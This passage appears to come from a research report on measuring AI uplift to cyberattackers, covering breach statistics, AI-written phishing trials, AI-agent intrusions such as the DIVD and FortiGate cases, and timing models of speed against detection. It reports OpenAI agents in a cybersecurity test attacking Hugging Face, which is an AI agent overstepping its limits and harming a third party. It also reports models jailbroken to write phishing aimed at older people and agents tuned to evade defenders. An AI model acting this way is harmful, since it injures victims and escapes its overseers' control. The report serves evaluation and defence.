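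Cheng and colleagues call for benchmarks that cover more stages of an attack. Evaluators could also make existing tests more realistic by hiding the software version, varying the settings and allowing only one attempt to run the finished exploit on a machine the model hasn't seen.

### How attackers got in

Records of real breaches show which routes worked for attackers. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from October 2024 to November 2025, with data from almost a hundred contributors. The table's figures come from the full edition (Verizon's *2026 DBIR*, 2026) and from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers Mandiant's own investigations in 2025.

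| First route in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing by email (Verizon includes text messages) | 16% | 6% |
| Deception in live conversation, often by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Stolen passwords | 13% | 9% |
| Access that another group had already gained | Not listed | 10% |

The two organisations report similar shares for exploits but for little else. They use different categories and have different clients. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, found that attackers used phishing to get in in more than a third of the cases it handled in early 2026 where it could determine the route. An evaluator should therefore use shares based on victims who resemble those in the threat model.

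Changes in these shares over time also need careful reading. In Verizon's data, the share of breaches that began with an exploit rose from 20% to 31% in a year, which weakens the claim that attackers rarely need exploits. The share that began with stolen passwords fell from 22% to 13%, but part of that drop comes from a new category for live deception, and the figure would have been 16% under the old method. Counting use after entry as well, attackers misused passwords in 39% of breaches.

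These shares don't measure how often each type of attack succeeds. If attackers send a billion phishing emails and try an exploit a million times, the two routes can produce the same number of breaches even though each exploit attempt is a thousand times as likely to work.

### How long flaws stay open

The exploit route depends on how quickly organisations install patches. Using data from more than 13,000 organisations, Verizon found that the median time to completely fix a vulnerability on CISA's list of those known to be exploited rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation had 16 such vulnerabilities to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024, and Verizon thinks this growing workload explains most of the delay.

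Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these vulnerabilities in 2025, yet a second dataset shows that just 9% of individual cases stayed open in the long run. Both figures can be right because the first counts a vulnerability as fixed only when an organisation has patched every affected machine, while the second counts each machine separately. An organisation that patches 99 of 100 affected servers does well by the second measure, but an attacker could still get in through the unpatched server.

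The second dataset also allows an estimate of how much attackers gain by writing exploits faster. In every year from 2022 to 2025, 60% to 70% of cases were still unfixed seven days after detection. In 2025, 35% were still unfixed after 28 days. An AI tool that cut the time to write an exploit from four weeks to one would nearly double the number of machines open to attack. This estimate is rough because Verizon counts from when a scanner detects the flaw, which may be well after the patch came out. Anthropic's patch-to-exploit study suggests that the time to write an exploit could shrink to hours for some flaws.

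Zero-days don't fit this calculation. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by a Mandiant executive (Kutscher, 2026), puts the average time from patch to exploitation at minus seven days, or a week before the patch. Zero-days must weigh heavily in an average that low, and it is a poor guide to firms like the wholesaler that attackers reach through old flaws. Verizon found that 80% of the listed vulnerabilities that attackers used almost daily dated from before 2024.

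### Phishing experiments

The best-known comparison of AI-written and human-written phishing is *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, from late 2024. The team recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and randomly divided them into four groups. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work and expected targeted marketing emails. They didn't know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the team would record who clicked on the link.

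| Message | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| The same, with a person stepping in to improve it | 56% |

The AI system searched the web for information about each participant, then wrote a profile and a personal email. Its research was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The experts wrote one email, an invitation to join a research project, for their whole group.

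With about 25 people in each group, the gap between the ordinary and the AI emails is too large to attribute to chance. Heiding and colleagues also conclude that AI performed on par with the experts, but the trial is too small to establish that. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 28 percentage points in the experts' favour to 28 in the AI's. Even if the two are equally persuasive, the AI system can write to each person separately at little extra cost. The experts' email worked because everyone in the group was a student or researcher, and it would not have suited a mixed group. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences. The trial therefore suggests that, compared with experts, AI provides uplift in throughput rather than in persuasiveness.

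The team based the ordinary email on real spam. Many mail programs blocked the first versions, so the team toned down the text until every program they tested accepted it. The 12% is therefore the click rate for an email that has already passed the filters. Attackers who send ordinary spam get fewer clicks per email sent, so the trial may understate how far they fall behind.

Filters could also stop the AI-written emails. In a separate test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails. If a filter caught the same share of an attacker's emails and 54% of the people who received the rest clicked, 100 emails would produce between one and two clicks. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails. Although the model flagged none of them, the sample is too small to rule out a filter that blocks one genuine email in six, which would be too many for office use.

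CSIS repeats a Microsoft finding that people are 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails. The 2024 trial's rates of 54% and 12% give exactly the same ratio, so the Microsoft figure may come from that trial. Evaluators shouldn't count it as independent confirmation unless they can trace it to different data.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports a newer trial on older people, whom criminals often target. Researchers got AI models to write phishing emails despite the models' safeguards, then sent one to three of them to each of 108 volunteers from two groups in California. Some volunteers clicked, including on an email that Meta AI wrote even though the request stated a malicious purpose. The trial shows that AI-written emails can deceive older people, but since AI wrote all the emails, it doesn't show that they do so more often than a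 human fraudster's. A follow-up could measure uplift by randomly giving half the volunteers messages that real fraudsters have used.

Phishing also happens by phone and text message. In the simulated phishing campaigns that Verizon analysed, the median click rate for these channels was 40% higher than for email. A model with modest scores for writing phishing emails might therefore help more with live conversation, which evaluators would have to test separately.

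### From a click to a break-in

In both trials, clicking led to a harmless web page. In a real attack, the victim might then have to type a password, approve a login or open a file. The attack would fail if the victim stopped there or the firm required a physical security key, so a rise in clicks may not produce an equal rise in break-ins.

Suppose the attacker emails all forty of the wholesaler's staff and needs just one to let him in. The table uses the click rates from the 2024 trial and three invented values for the chance that a click leads to access.

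| Chance that a click gives access | Break-in with ordinary email | Break-in with AI email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | Nearly 100% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 38% | 89% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 4.7% | 19% | 4.2 |

If every click gives access, the ordinary email already works and AI adds almost nothing. The 4.5-fold gain in clicks raises the chance of a break-in by the same factor only when break-ins are rare. The absolute increase is largest in the middle row, where the firm has some protection but not enough. All three rows assume that staff act independently and nobody warns the contractor, who could reset passwords after the first report.

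The breach records fit the idea that better messages haven't yet led to many more break-ins at organisations. Verizon examined data from Anthropic on 793 people or groups that had used its models for malicious cyber activity. Phishing made up 44% of the entry techniques they sought help with. Yet phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in several years, and Verizon suggests that AI may not be raising its success rate. In Mandiant's data, the share for email phishing fell from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025, which Kutscher attributes to better automated defences.

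This evidence is weaker than it looks. The number of breaches caused by phishing can rise every year while its share of breaches stays the same, if other routes grow as fast. Mandiant also changed its phishing categories for 2025, which may explain part of the latest drop. Verizon's data leave out fraud against individuals, where a persuasive message may be all the criminal needs.

### The FortiGate campaign

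An attack in early 2026 shows that AI can help a lot with one route to first access and little with another. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group seeking money, who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Amazon's investigators found the attacker's plans, programs and notes on a server open to the internet.

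The attacker looked for firewalls whose administration page was reachable from the internet, then tried common passwords on them, without using any flaw in the firewalls themselves. This worked where the owner had chosen a weak password and didn't require a second proof of identity. The firewalls' settings contained more passwords and a map of the network behind them, which let the attacker take over the central Windows accounts of several organisations.

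The attacker used AI services from at least two companies to plan the attacks and write most of the programs. AWS infers this partly from the code, which failed in unusual cases and had comments that merely repeated function names. It judges that attacks on this scale would once have required a larger and more skilled team.

Inside the networks, the attacker tried to exploit known vulnerabilities and mostly failed. The attacker's notes record patched services, closed connections and flaws that didn't apply to the version in use. AWS says the attacker couldn't fix failed exploits or improvise when the AI's plan didn't match what they found. At one victim, they concluded that the most important systems were "well-protected" and offered no way in. When they met stronger defences, they generally moved on to easier targets.

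Seven months later, the PaperCut attacker's agents were sorting errors and repairing exploit code between rounds. Comparing the two attacks doesn't reliably measure progress in AI, because the attackers used different models against different software and may have differed in skill.

The FortiGate figures aren't enough to measure the uplift either. AWS doesn't report how many firewalls the attacker tried, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Some organisations owned several of the 600 devices, so there were fewer victims than devices. Guessing common passwords on thousands of devices was also routine before AI, and a competent criminal could have done this with existing tools. AI probably helped more by writing programs to sort the stolen settings and by planning the next steps, which this attacker might not have managed alone.

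### Measures and baselines

Three measures would fill most of these gaps:

- *Field success per attempt*: the share of attempts that give working access, with every message or exploit sent in the denominator, including those that filters stop.
- *Attempts before blocking*: how many tries the attacker gets before a filter, a lockout or a person stops them.
- *Cost per first access*: all spending, including failed attempts, divided by the number of targets entered.

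The second measure can depend on the AI tool as well as the defences. Mail programs rejected the spam in the 2024 trial partly because they matched its text or links to earlier reports. An AI tool that words every email differently might get more of them through before a filter starts blocking them. A test with a single email can't measure this effect.

Each route also needs its own baseline.

| Route | Fair comparison |
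|---|---|
| Exploit | A person of the same skill with public exploits and scanners |
| Stolen or guessed passwords | Existing login tools with the same list of passwords |
| Email phishing | A good expert template, sent to similar people through the same filters |
| Phone call | A human caller with the same information about the victim |

Measuring AI help requires attention to the tools that already exist. For the typical technique that the 793 users in Anthropic's data sought help with, Verizon found 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools that already used it. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques were rare, meaning that at most one known tool used them.

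Suppose two equally skilled teams attack two identical sets of 100 practice firms, some of which have installed the patch. Each gateway locks an attacker out after three failed attempts. The team without AI tries every firm. The team with AI skips 35 that the tool classifies as patched. Every successful attack by either team works on the first try.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Firms entered | 10 | 15 |
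| Firms that locked the team out | 90 | 50 |
| Attempts | 280 | 165 |
| Field success per attempt | 3.6% | 9.1% |
| Total cost | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Cost per first access | $200 | $100 |

The tool more than doubles success per attempt and halves the cost of each entry. The evaluator should repeat the test with more teams, because the difference between 10 and 15 firms could easily be luck.

AI saves a group less if the group has a cheap alternative, as with the choice between exploits and bought passwords. One alternative is to use access that another group gained earlier. Kutscher reports that this was the most common way into ransomware victims' systems in 2025, at 30% of cases, double the share in 2024.

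## Measuring AI help with avoiding detection and keeping access

A ransomware group that has bought access to the wholesaler's network can still lose it before making any money. The contractor may notice the group and disconnect it, or a restart may cut off its access. An AI tool can help the group stay hidden longer or finish before anyone reacts. A test that measures only hiding would miss the help with speed, which stands out more in the attacks of 2026.

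### What defenders can see

Defenders usually look for intruders in the records that computers keep of logins, new programs, network connections and changes to files. Most of these records could have innocent explanations, so someone has to decide which ones point to an attack.

| Attacker's step | What the wholesaler's systems may record | What the contractor can do |
|---|---|---|
| First access | An odd request to the gateway, or a login from a new place | Block the sender, take the gateway offline |
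| Persistence | A new account, or a program that starts by itself | Remove it and look for others |
| Lateral movement | One machine logging in to many others | Cut that machine off |
| Domain takeover | An administrator's account in use at an unusual hour | Disable the account |
| Copying files | A large transfer out of the network | Close the connection |
| Encryption | Thousands of files changing within minutes | Shut down the servers, restore the backup |

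Responding early is usually cheaper and more effective. A firm can block one sender at almost no cost, but shutting down its servers stops its business.

Mandiant reports that some intruders remain unnoticed for long periods on devices at the edge of a network, such as the wholesaler's gateway, because these devices typically don't supply the usual activity logs. *Rapport OM, logbestanden en nieuwe lekken in Citrix* (Lahousse, 2026) summarises an official commission's findings on such a case at the Dutch public prosecution service. Attackers used a zero-day in the service's Citrix NetScaler systems and had planted a back door by 19 June 2025, but nobody was monitoring those systems. In October 2026 the Dutch intelligence services and the national cyber security centre asked organisations to store their logs centrally for at least six months, because victims often can't produce any.

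### From an alert to a response

An alert stops an attack only if a person or an automatic system acts on it. Monitoring software compares the records with known signs of trouble and raises an alert if they match. An analyst decides whether the alert is real, then works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls. Someone with the authority orders *containment*, which means cutting the attacker off from them. The defenders then clean up by removing the attacker's programs, closing the way in and replacing stolen passwords.

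Each of these steps can cause a delay. The wholesaler's contractor might not see Saturday's alert until Monday, and then need the owner's permission to disconnect the server that takes orders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* (2026) quotes a manager at an IT services company who advises organisations to agree in advance on who can make such decisions.

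AI can shorten some of the delays. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that the company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, detected in July. Language models sorted its security records, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack in hours from more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's incident report of August 2026 attributes the attack to a swarm of its own agents that were taking a cybersecurity test. Evaluators measuring how well an AI tool evades detection should therefore test it against defenders who also use AI.

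### The timing model

A simple model shows how speed and stealth compare. Let *d* be the time an attack needs and *m* the average time until the defenders contain it, both counted from first access. If the chance of containment is the same in every hour, the attacker finishes first with probability

*P* = e^(−*d*/*m*).

The table gives the results for two values of *m*. The second value could represent an attacker who hides twice as well, or a defender who responds half as fast.

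| Length of attack | Finishes first if containment takes 24 hours on average | Finishes first if it takes 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 98% |
| 6 hours | 78% | 88% |
| 24 hours | 37% | 61% |
| 72 hours | 5% | 22% |

The chance of success depends only on the ratio of *d* to *m*, so halving the length of the attack helps as much as doubling the time to containment. An AI tool that shortens an attack from 72 hours to 6 raises the chance of success from 5% to 78%. To match that by stealth alone, the tool would have to increase the average time to containment to 12 days for a 72-hour attack.

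Speed can make up for a good deal of noise. If the six-hour attack sets off so many alerts that average containment time falls from 24 hours to 8, the attacker still finishes before being contained 47% of the time, more than nine times as often as in the slow, quiet attack. But the benefit of speed shrinks as attacks get shorter. With containment still averaging 24 hours, cutting the attack from 6 hours to 1 raises the success rate by only 18 percentage points, because most six-hour attacks already succeed.

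*AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* (Lahousse, 2026) reports that in some attacks Unit 42 examined, the median gap between two commands fell from 23.9 seconds under human control to 1.4 seconds after an AI agent took over. At those intervals, an intrusion of 1,000 commands would take a person 6.6 hours and an agent 23 minutes. If defenders contained intrusions after 24 hours on average, the person would have a 76% chance of finishing before containment and the agent a 98% chance. The real difference could be larger, because the median doesn't reflect the hours when a person sleeps or stops to think, or smaller, because an agent that guesses a lot may need many more commands.

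### What a constant rate gets wrong

The model assumes that containment is as likely in the first hour as in the thirtieth. Real defenders have to notice the attack, start responding, and then cut the attacker off, so very early containment is rare. Organisations also differ. In the next table, the average containment time stays at 24 hours, but the spread of times around that average changes.

| Pattern of containment | 6-hour attack finishes first | 72-hour attack finishes first |
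|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 78% | 5% |
| Always exactly 24 hours | 100% | 0% |
| Three steps in a row, averaging 8 hours each | 96% | 0.6% |
| Half the firms average 2 hours, the other half 46 | 46% | 10% |

With three steps in a row, a fast attacker does better than the constant-rate model predicts and a slow one does worse. With a mixture of firms, the opposite happens, because the well-defended half stops most of the fast attacks, while a slow attacker can still succeed at firms where hardly anyone is looking for intruders. An evaluator therefore needs the distribution of containment times, which an average from one well-run security team won't provide.

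The rate also changes during an attack. It falls at night and at weekends if nobody is on duty, and it jumps when the attacker does something conspicuous, such as encrypting a server. A surge of attacks can lower it everywhere. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) warns that companies may then struggle to get outside investigators. If AI tools cause such surges, they give each attacker more time even if they don't help hide the attacks.

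Finally, the model treats an attack as a complete success or a complete failure, but a group that the contractor cuts off halfway through may already have the payroll records. For theft, a better model would estimate how much the attacker can copy before containment.

### Time undetected and time to spread

Companies that sell security services publish most of the figures on how long intruders go unnoticed and how fast they move. Mandiant sells incident response, and its annual report draws on more than 500,000 hours of that work in 2025. CrowdStrike sells monitoring software and publishes a "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another. Both companies benefit if customers worry about fast or hidden attackers, though that doesn't make their measurements wrong. The FBI doesn't sell security services, but its figure covers only some of the incidents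 it knows about.

| Source | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Time from break-in to discovery | Median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 |
| Mandiant | The same, for espionage | Median of 122 days |
| Mandiant | Time from first access to hand-off to a second group | Median of 22 seconds in 2025, down from over 8 hours in 2022 |
| CrowdStrike, *2026 Global Threat Report* | Time from first access to another machine, for criminals | Average of 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 |
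| FBI | Time from first targeting to privileged access, in attacks with the AI tool ARTEX | Under 3 hours in some cases |

The first figure, often called *dwell time*, ends with discovery, whereas the *m* of the timing model ends with containment. Attackers can end the dwell time themselves by leaving a ransom note, even if the defenders saw nothing. A group that breaks in and encrypts everything within an hour therefore produces a very short dwell time, which looks like excellent detection. The figure also excludes intrusions that nobody has discovered.

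Mandiant says the rise from 11 to 14 days probably reflects attackers' growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. It also attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers who get hired under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days. But if Mandiant handled more of these long cases in 2025, the overall median would rise even if no attacker had become better at hiding. Either way, the figure doesn't show how much AI contributed.

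In many ransomware cases, one group breaks into a network and another does the damage. The time that fell to 22 seconds is the gap between the break-in and the handoff to the second group, not the time attackers need to take over a network. The first group used to sell its access on criminal markets, which took hours or longer, but Mandiant now sees more of these groups working directly with a partner. Criminals could have made this change without AI. It still means that the wholesaler may need to act within minutes on an alert about a seemingly minor infection.

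CrowdStrike's breakout time comes closest to measuring spread. It covers only intruders who reached a second machine, so it leaves out attacks that defenders stopped on the first. The attack may also be far from over at that point, because the intruder may still have to become domain administrator, which the PaperCut attacker is known to have managed at only a few victims.

### The attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure

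An attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) in September 2026 shows how the delays add up. DIVD is a non-profit, staffed mainly by volunteers, that looks for vulnerable systems and warns their owners. An AI agent used two zero-days in Zammad, DIVD's helpdesk software, to run commands on the server and take full control of it within seconds. The agent then reached other services and copied data. Lahousse reports that DIVD later named the tool as ARTEX, a freely available AI agent framework made for testing networks by attacking them.

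The agent made little attempt to stay hidden, or hid badly. The institute called the attack "loud and very very messy", according to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026). The agent's methods interfered with each other, and it explained its actions in its scripts at such length that investigators found the scripts easier to analyse.

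Infosecurity Magazine gives the timeline that the security company Symantec took from the institute's assessment report.

| Phase | Duration | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Attack begins until detection | 19 minutes | 1% |
| Detection until the response begins | 19 hours | 67% |
| Response begins until containment | 9 hours | 32% |

The total is a little over 28 hours. If the agent had gone unnoticed for twice as long, 38 minutes, it would have gained about 1% more time. A defender could have cut the agent's time by far more by responding sooner. If the institute had started containment as soon as it detected the attack and still needed nine hours, the agent would have had less than nine and a half hours in total. In the constant-rate model, a change like that lowers the success rate of a six-hour attack from 81% to 53%.

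Symantec analyst Dick O'Brien, whose company sells products that block attacks automatically, concludes that defenders can't compete with attackers who operate at machine speed. The timeline only partly supports him. The longest delay was the 19 hours before the response began, which depended more on who was available than on how fast the agent worked. A company with a security team on duty around the clock might have started responding within minutes, although the agent would still have taken over the first server before anyone could act.

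The institute also credits *network segmentation*, along with its responders, with keeping the attackers from going deeper. Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't freely reach the rest. It helps even while everyone is asleep, because it slows the attack. In the timing model, stretching an attack from 6 hours to 24 lowers its chance of success from 78% to 37%, the same improvement as reducing average containment time from 24 hours to 6.

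Accounts of the attack disagree about the date. Help Net Security puts it on 21 September, while Infosecurity Magazine says the institute noticed suspicious activity on the 24th. The institute's response team, DIVD CSIRT, lists the case as starting on the 22nd and published its first post on the 24th. A response that began 19 hours after detection on the 21st would fit that start date, so the 24th is probably the date of the announcement.

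### Who needs lasting access

An extortion group can leave once it has copied and encrypted a firm's files. If it finishes in an hour, it hardly needs access that would survive a restart the following week. A spy who wants to read the same firm's email for a year needs access that outlasts restarts, new passwords and perhaps an incomplete clean-up.

Under the timing model, if defenders find and remove intruders at a constant rate with a median of 122 days, the spy keeps access for a full year about 13% of the time. With a median of 14 days, the spy would almost never keep it that long. The extortion group would finish its one-hour job well over 99% of the time in both cases. A tool that raised the median from 14 days to 122 would therefore help the spy a great deal but barely help the extortion group.

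The same calculation shows a limit of the Dutch advice on logs. If the median stay is 122 days, more than a third of spies would still be in the network after six months. By the time defenders found them, the logs showing how they got in might be gone.

AI agents can set up lasting access if someone wants them to. In November 2026 the Belgian security company NVISO described a back door found after a break-in in Belgium. According to Lahousse, NVISO believes that the agent ARTEX planted it and that the operator had asked for this, because such agents normally steal quickly and leave nothing lasting except stolen passwords. A series of quick thefts therefore doesn't show that a model can't keep access, since nobody may have told it to. This single case can't show whether the agent did it better than a person would have. Stolen passwords also give lasting access until the victim changes them.

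"Persistence" can mean keeping access to a system or repeatedly trying to get in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses the second sense when it says the new tools offer no new capabilities but let attackers work quickly and persistently at low cost. An AI agent may keep trying for longer than a person would. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports Amazon's finding that agents run by a group with links to China spent nearly a full day failing to break into university servers, then found a zero-day in medical imaging software and got in.

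### Agents against real defenders

Controlled tests of AI agents against people trying to stop them are rare, so most of the evidence comes from real attacks. In these attacks, the agents often get in even though they are easy to notice. Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed logins in one campaign, peaking at 2,900 a minute. Lahousse reports that in several of the break-ins, the attackers had extensive rights within three hours of their first attempt. Automatic blocking could have stopped many of those logins, but a person reading alerts once a day would have responded too late.

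The security company Eye Security got closer to an experiment. During a several-day attack on a customer, one of its researchers found text in ARTEX's program that makes the agent give up on a target. The company set the customer's firewall to answer the agent's requests with that text, and the attack traffic fell. An ordinary refusal, by contrast, kept the agent trying. This was one customer and one tool, with no comparison group, so the traffic might have fallen anyway. An operator can also remove the text now that it is public. Still, the episode shows why a live defender matters in a test, because how a system refuses a request can change what an agent does next.

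Eye Security also claims that AI agents get round missing or weak protections but don't break those that are in place. That seems too strong, because the agents in the Dutch and university attacks got in through zero-days, which the victims could not have patched. The claim better fits what happened inside the Dutch institute, where segmentation held. CISA takes a similar but more careful position in an alert of 30 November, reported by Geller (2026) in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*. The agency, which has responded to numerous US incidents involving agentic AI tools, says the tools don't change which protections organisations need but make them more urgent.

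### Why a score without defenders says little

A test with no defenders rewards behaviour that would expose a real attacker. An AI agent can try every password and every server, take all night and repeat its mistakes without losing any access it has gained.

Suppose agent A completes 60 of 100 undefended runs and sets off 40 alerts per run, while agent B completes 45 and sets off 3 per run. The table shows how many runs each agent would complete if every alert had a small, independent chance of leading to a response that ends the attack.

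| Chance that an alert ends the attack | Agent A completes | Agent B completes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no defenders) | 60 | 45 |
| 0.5% | 49 | 44 |
| 2% | 27 | 42 |

The agent with the lower score is more dangerous against the more attentive defender. Real alerts aren't independent, since several about the same machine attract more attention than one. That would probably hurt agent A even more.

Tests of evasion have the same problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best on Google DeepMind's operational security challenges, with 40%, but the score counted hidden pieces of text that the model found, not how long a working security team would have taken to notice it. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre found in a laboratory that ARTEX could take over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). Those figures help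 estimate speed and cost, but to estimate evasion we would also need the number of alerts and the time a defender took to act on them.

A score from a test without defenders can also understate what a model can do. An agent that acts conspicuously in such a test may become much stealthier if its operator tells it that detection means failure. A real attacker would give that instruction, so the evaluator should give it too.

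### Testing with live or replayed defenders

The most realistic test uses a live security team that protects a practice network while people do ordinary work on it. The team shouldn't know when the attack will come, or whether one will come that week. Such tests are expensive, and the team learns from each attack, so evaluators can run only a few.

A cheaper method is to record everything the practice network logs during an attack, mix those records with ordinary activity, and give them to analysts or monitoring software. An evaluator can replay one attack to twenty security teams and compare their results. But the recorded attacker can't react to the defenders, and a decision to cut off a machine doesn't change what happens next. Evaluators could use replays to measure detection and save the live tests for containment and clean-up.

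Four measures cover most of what matters:

- *Alerts per completed step*: the number of alerts divided by the number of attack steps that succeeded, including alerts from failed attempts.
- *Time to detection*: the time until a person or an automatic system recognises an attack, since an alert that nobody reads protects no one.
- *Time to containment*: the time until the attacker can no longer act, with the wait before the response reported separately.
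- *Survival after clean-up*: the share of runs in which the attacker can still get in once the defenders have declared the network clean.

Evaluators also have to account for undetected attacks. Suppose defenders detect four of ten attacks, after 1, 2, 3 and 6 hours, and the other six finish undetected after 8 hours each. Averaging only the four detected attacks gives 3 hours, which makes the defenders look much faster than they are. If the detection rate is constant, a better estimate of the average time to detection is the total time during which detection was possible (12 + 48 = 60 hours) divided by the four detections, or 15 hours.

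The baseline is an equally skilled team using existing tools against the same kind of defenders. In this invented example, each group carries out 20 attacks.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for the attack | 30 hours | 3 hours |
| Alerts per completed step | 1 | 4 |
| Average time to containment | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| Attacker finishes first (constant rate) | 47% | 74% |
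| Access survives clean-up | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The AI tool makes the attackers four times as noisy, and the defenders contain them four times as fast, so an evaluator who measured only evasion would report negative uplift. But the attack is also ten times as fast, so an extortion group would succeed much more often with the tool. A spy who needs months of access would gain nothing from the speed and would probably be better off without the tool, although the difference between 6 out of 20 and 2 out of 20 could be due to chance.

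## Measuring AI help with turning access into damage

An attacker who breaks into a network and evades its defenders has done little harm until the owner loses money, data or working time. Causing that loss can take a lot of work, much of it not technical. Leaked records from two criminal groups show how many people they employed for jobs other than writing exploits, and recent payment data show that more intrusions don't reliably bring in more money. Evaluators who stop a test once the attacker controls the network don't measure this later work or the loss it causes.

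### What each kind of harm requires

A group that has got into the wholesaler's network could use its access in several ways. The last row of the table applies to a target such as an electricity company.

| Aim | Technical work after entry | Other work | One defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Find files and copy them out | Judge what they are worth, find a buyer | Limits on large outgoing transfers |
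| Extortion | Reach the servers, destroy backups, encrypt | Set a demand, negotiate, launder the payment | An offline backup |
| Fraud | Get into a mailbox or payment account | Imitate someone the victim trusts, move the money on | A phone call to confirm new bank details |
| Espionage | Stay hidden and keep copying | Select, translate and interpret | Central logs that someone reads |
| Physical disruption | Reach the equipment that controls a process | Understand the process, choose the moment | A separate control network and manual operation |

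Fraud can require little technical work. If the group can read the sales manager's email, it can write to a restaurant that owes the wholesaler $60,000 and send a new account number for the payment. The group still needs a convincing message and somebody to receive the money.

Some North Korean fraudsters gain access to companies without an exploit, by getting hired as remote IT workers. AI gives them uplift in throughput. CSIS describes how they use it to invent identities, disguise their faces in video interviews and do the programming they were hired for, so that one person can hold three or four jobs at once.

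### How Conti and Black Basta divided the work

Conti was one of the largest ransomware groups until February 2022, when a leaker published about 168,000 of its internal messages. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) studied the messages and traced the group's Bitcoin payments. In one message, a manager lists the monthly salaries in his part of the organisation, which mostly handled development and infrastructure.

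| Team | People | Monthly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 |
| Gathering public information | 4 | $9,000 |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 |

Reverse engineers take software apart to learn how it works, which helps with exploits but also with getting malicious programs past antivirus software. Even if all the reverse engineers and researchers had worked only on exploits, they would have been 22 of the 81 people on this list and received a quarter of the pay. The share of exploit work across the whole business was probably lower, because most of the people who broke into networks and negotiated with victims weren't on the list.

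Many of those people were *affiliates*, who attack victims with a ransomware group's software in return for a share of the ransom. They typically find the victims, move through the networks, copy the data and negotiate. Gray and colleagues found 17 Conti payment addresses from which the money went straight to two parties in exact percentages. The group's cut ranged from 5% to 40% and was most often 20%, leaving 80% for the affiliate. Conti's software was evidently worth less to the business than the work of using it on victims.

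Salaries made up at least $21.9 million of the $31.2 million in expenses that Gray and colleagues traced. They conclude that ransomware operations centre on "mundane tasks of operating infrastructure", and that the most important members were the managers who oversaw the work and approved payments.

AI could do many of those mundane tasks, but saving the wages would hardly have mattered to Conti. The 81 people cost about $1.8 million a year, while the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis attributed $180 million in ransoms to Conti in 2021. AI would have made a bigger difference by letting the same people attack more victims, or by letting a handful of people do the work Conti hired dozens to do.

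Groups may be getting smaller. Coveware, which helps extortion victims respond, predicted in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that attackers would keep shrinking their operations to reduce costs and risks. In the second quarter of 2026, "lone wolf" attackers were its largest category, at 17% of cases (*Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, 2026). Coveware does not say in either report how much AI contributed to this.

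Black Basta, a ransomware group that included former Conti associates, suffered a similar leak in February 2025. The leak contains nearly 200,000 messages sent between September 2023 and September 2024, according to eSentire's *Initial Takeaways from the Black Basta Chat Leaks*. Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* describes at least two offices, probably in or near Moscow, with specialists in infrastructure, initial access, disguising malware, development and negotiation. Independent affiliates worked online in their own teams.

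Black Basta used exploits, but Health-ISAC's *Inside Black Basta* (2025) reports that it preferred readily available ones and reacted quickly to new security warnings. It looked for firms with high revenue and known weaknesses. It also considered how best to deceive people by phone. LevelBlue's *Inside Black Basta* describes messages about assigning female callers to male victims and vice versa.

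Chat records don't show how many hours each person worked. Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*, counted 450 accounts in the Conti messages, half of which wrote to no more than two others. A short sample of the messages quickly picks up the busiest accounts but misses many of the less active ones. One person may also have used several accounts, and more than ten weeks of messages are missing. An exploit writer who worked alone and seldom wrote to anyone would barely appear. The leaks are therefore good evidence that ransomware needs many kinds of labour, but they don't show exactly what share of it went into exploits.

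### An agent that copied a database

In May 2026 the security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion in which an AI agent seems to have done the work after initial access. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker entered through a vulnerable data-analysis program, stole passwords and keys, and used them to reach an internal database. The agent then copied its contents.

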